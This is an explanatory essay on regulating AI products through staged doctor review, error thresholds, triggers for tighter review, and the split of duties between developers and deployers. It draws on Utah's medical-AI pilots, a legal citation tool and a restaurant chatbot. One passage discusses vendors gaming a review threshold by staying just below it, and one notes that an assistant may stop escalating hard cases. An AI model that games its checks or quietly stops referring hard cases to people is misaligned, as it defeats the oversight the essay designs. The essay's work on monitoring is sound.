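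In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it began, called for its suspension. The state later set up a working group with the board and started an independent review of the results. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires each group of drugs to reach 250 separately. This closes a gap, since a group that made up 2 percent of prescriptions would have contributed only about five of the original 250.

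### When to loosen review and when to tighten it

For a clinical assistant that advises on treatment, the duty should fall on the clinic or company that offers it to patients, with a named doctor responsible for its use. The regulator approves a list of conditions and hard stops, and assigns outside clinicians to review the cases. These reviewers count serious errors, meaning advice that could have caused lasting harm, and ignore disagreements over which acceptable treatment is better.

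| Stage | Review | Result needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor makes a decision for each patient before seeing the assistant's, and nothing reaches the patient without the doctor's approval | No more than 2 serious errors in 300 patients, and no missed hard stop in 3,000 invented ones |
| 2 | The assistant acts, and a doctor reviews every case within a day | No more than 4 serious errors in the next 1,000 patients |
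| 3 | A doctor reviews 100 randomly chosen cases a month | None, because this stage continues for as long as the assistant is in use |

The standard becomes stricter as the review becomes lighter. An assistant with a serious-error rate of 2 percent would have only about a 6 percent chance of passing stage 1, and one with a rate of 1 percent would have about a 3 percent chance of passing stage 2. Utah's agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, has a similar progression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to agree with a physician on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, which the physician reviews in advance, and on more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which the physician reviews afterwards. If physicians disagreed with the AI 1.5 percent of the time, it would have about a two-in-three chance of passing the first test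 and a 7 percent chance of passing the second.

Later reviews should cover a minimum number of cases as well as a minimum share. Ten percent of 5,000 prescriptions is a large enough sample, but ten percent of 50 is five, which would reveal only a very high error rate.

In Utah, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The system then stops acting on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. The trigger is sensible, but it comes after the harm and depends on somebody connecting the harm with the prescription. Patients whose treatment merely fails may think the problem is their skin rather than the prescription.

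Other triggers can act earlier. Three serious errors in a month's sample of 100 could return the assistant to stage 1. An assistant with a true serious-error rate of 0.5 percent would trigger this by chance about one month in 70, while one that had deteriorated to 5 percent would trigger it within a month 88 percent of the time. A false alarm takes up some of the doctors' time, so the threshold can be lower than it would be for a fine. A new underlying model, a new drug or a new group of patients should also restart the stages for whatever has changed. A sudden fall in the share of cases that the assistant passes to a person should be investigated, because the assistant may no longer be detecting difficult cases.

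The state also has to define a review, or companies may count a doctor clicking through a long list as one. Utah published a draft law in November 2026 that would define a meaningful review as one in which a licensed provider evaluates the output for the particular patient before it reaches them (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). The draft distinguishes between systems that wait for a provider's decision, systems that act first under an approved protocol, and systems that diagnose or prescribe without meaningful review. By that definition, only the first stage in the table, before the assistant begins to act alone, includes meaningful review.

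### The restaurant that adds allergens

A legal tool and an acne service have stable purposes, but the restaurant in Coglianese and Crum's example changed the purpose of its order-taking system by adding allergen questions.

Suppose the ordering system passed a test of 1,000 orders with an error rate of 1 percent. The restaurant usually makes up for a wrong order with a free dessert. The test contained no questions about allergens, so it didn't measure how accurately the system answers them, but the restaurant can truthfully advertise that its system passed.

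Using real customers' questions for the next test would not necessarily expose the problem. Suppose that 1 percent of questions now concern allergens and that the model gets 10 percent of those wrong. The average error rate becomes

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 percent

which no affordable test could distinguish from 1 percent. But if customers ask 200 questions a day, the restaurant gives somebody a wrong answer about an allergen every five days on average.

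The rule therefore has to include a way to detect the change of use itself. The restaurant, or the company that supplies its ordering system, should declare what the system is for and set it to pass other questions to staff. Software can sort each week's questions by subject and report any undeclared subjects. Most of these, such as parking, need no further action. A regulator could publish a short list of dangerous subjects, including allergens, drug doses and emergencies, that a deployer may add only after a separate test.

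For allergens, that test can be simple. The kitchen keeps a table of ingredients, the chatbot may answer only from that table, and the tester asks about each major allergen in every dish. A menu of 60 dishes and 14 allergens gives 840 combinations, few enough for software to test each one in several wordings. The restaurant must repeat the test whenever a recipe changes, and a customer with an allergy should always be able to ask the staff.

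Nolla's contract is stricter about the same danger. Its exemption covers only the services in its proposal, and any change needs a written amendment signed by all the parties. Requiring a signed amendment would be excessive for a restaurant that wants its chatbot to recommend wine.

### What the developer owes and what the deployer owes

The restaurant knows which questions it allows and the developer knows how the model works, but each knows little about the other's part. A workable division gives each of them the duties it has the information to carry out.

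| | Developer of the model | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on common tests, separately for each subject | Errors in its own users' questions, especially on dangerous subjects |
| Process duties | Study likely uses, publish known weaknesses, warn deployers before changing the model | Declare the uses, restrict the product to them, test a dangerous use before adding it |
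| Who checks | An AI regulator's auditors, who also repeat some of the tests | The regulator for that business, such as a food inspector |
| What triggers action | A new model, or similar errors reported by several deployers | A new dangerous subject, a new model, or a serious complaint |

Coglianese and Crum want AI companies to have routines for telling users about known problems and for hearing about new ones. If 2,000 restaurants each discover one wrong answer about sesame in a year, each may dismiss it as an isolated mistake, but a developer that receives 2,000 similar reports can see a fault in its model. Deployers should therefore have to report serious errors to the developer, and the developer should have to count them and tell its other customers about the pattern.

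Advance notice of a model change matters because a deployer's test results apply only to the model it tested. A developer could give 30 days' notice of a new version and keep the old one available during that time, unless it has to correct a dangerous fault immediately.

Developers will want to avoid responsibility by banning risky uses in their terms of service. A ban is reasonable if the developer enforces it. A developer that forbids medical use but knowingly earns money from hundreds of pharmacies should have the same duties as one that allows medical use.

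Often a third company buys access to a model and sells a finished ordering system to restaurants. That company chooses the instructions and documents, so it should normally bear the deployer's duties. The restaurant would keep only the duties it alone can carry out, such as updating its table of ingredients.

When a developer offers a chatbot directly to the public, it is also the deployer and has both sets of duties. It can't declare a list of uses, because people will ask about anything, but it can sort a random sample of conversations by subject to find out which dangerous subjects are common. For questions with a recognised reference, such as doses, statutory deadlines and emergency numbers, the regulator could set a limit of 1 percent and test each subject separately. For everything else, the developer would publish its results on common tests and follow a plan for finding and reducing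 errors.

The plan has to respond to uses that nobody predicted. Suppose questions about mixing cleaning products rise from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 1 in 5,000 after a popular video. The average error rate would barely move, but the developer should notice the growth and test the subject within days. An auditor could ask for the ten fastest-growing subjects of the past year and the date the developer first tested each.

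### A result that triggers a process duty

The rule for the legal tool requires the vendor to investigate if more than 32 citations in 400 are unsupported. Most vendors never exceed that limit, so the regulator can save its inspectors for the products that need them. Triggering an investigation also makes sense when the measurements are too rough to justify a fine.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that nothing happens if the measurement misses the problem. Companies may also work to stay just below the threshold without making their products more reliable, for instance by no longer citing cases on difficult points.

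Bunching just below the threshold would be one sign of this. Suppose 12 vendors have rates between 7 and 8 percent and only one has a rate between 8 and 9. If a vendor were equally likely to fall in either range, a split at least this uneven in the vendors' favour would occur less than one time in 500. Another sign would be a steady test score while complaints and court findings rose. The regulator can respond by moving the threshold without notice and by investigating a few randomly chosen vendors below it.

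### A process that earns a lighter test

A regulator could also do less testing of a company that has a good plan and a reliable record of following it. A deployer that would normally be tested on 1,000 answers every quarter might instead have a yearly test of 200. This gives companies a reason to invest in prevention and saves money on grading.

This arrangement fails when the plan reads well but doesn't work in practice, because the lighter test may be too small to reveal the problem. If a product's error rate doubled from 1 to 2 percent, the expected number of errors in 200 answers would rise from two to four. A product whose error rate had stayed at 1 percent would make four or more errors in about 14 percent of such tests, so four errors would give the regulator little reason to suspect a change.

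To check whether the discount is justified, the regulator can give the full test each year to a random tenth of the companies that have earned it. If the tested companies are no more accurate than companies without approved plans, approval isn't identifying the reliable ones. Utah's pilots reverse the order, so companies earn a lighter process through measured results. This is safer where errors can cause lasting harm, provided the remaining sample is large enough to detect a decline.

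### Company limits that an auditor enforces

When uses are too varied for a regulator to set every limit, companies can set their own limits and auditors can hold them to those limits. Coglianese and Crum expect the regulator's main challenge to be getting firms to use their superior knowledge to set internal standards that protect the public. A developer might promise that its chatbot will give a wrong emergency number no more than 1 time in 5,000. An auditor would test the chatbot against that promise, and if it exceeded that rate, the developer would have to correct the fault or withdraw the feature.

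Companies have a reason to choose limits they are sure to meet. A regulator should be suspicious if no company ever breaches its limit, or if similar products have very different limits. Suppose three pharmacy chatbots have limits of 0.1, 0.1 and 2 percent for wrong doses. The third chatbot may get harder questions, but its company should have to show the auditor that it does.

Utah lets a company propose its own benchmarks, but the state's AI office and the profession's regulator must approve them, with advice from clinicians. The state then publishes the agreement, which lets rivals and researchers compare the figures at almost no cost to the regulator.

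Limits also become too loose as models improve. An automatic rule, such as lowering each company's limit to its best result from the previous year, would punish companies for doing well and tempt them to hold improvements back. It would be better to review all the limits for one use together every year and base the new ones on what several careful companies have achieved, so that no company's own success determines how strict its next limit is.
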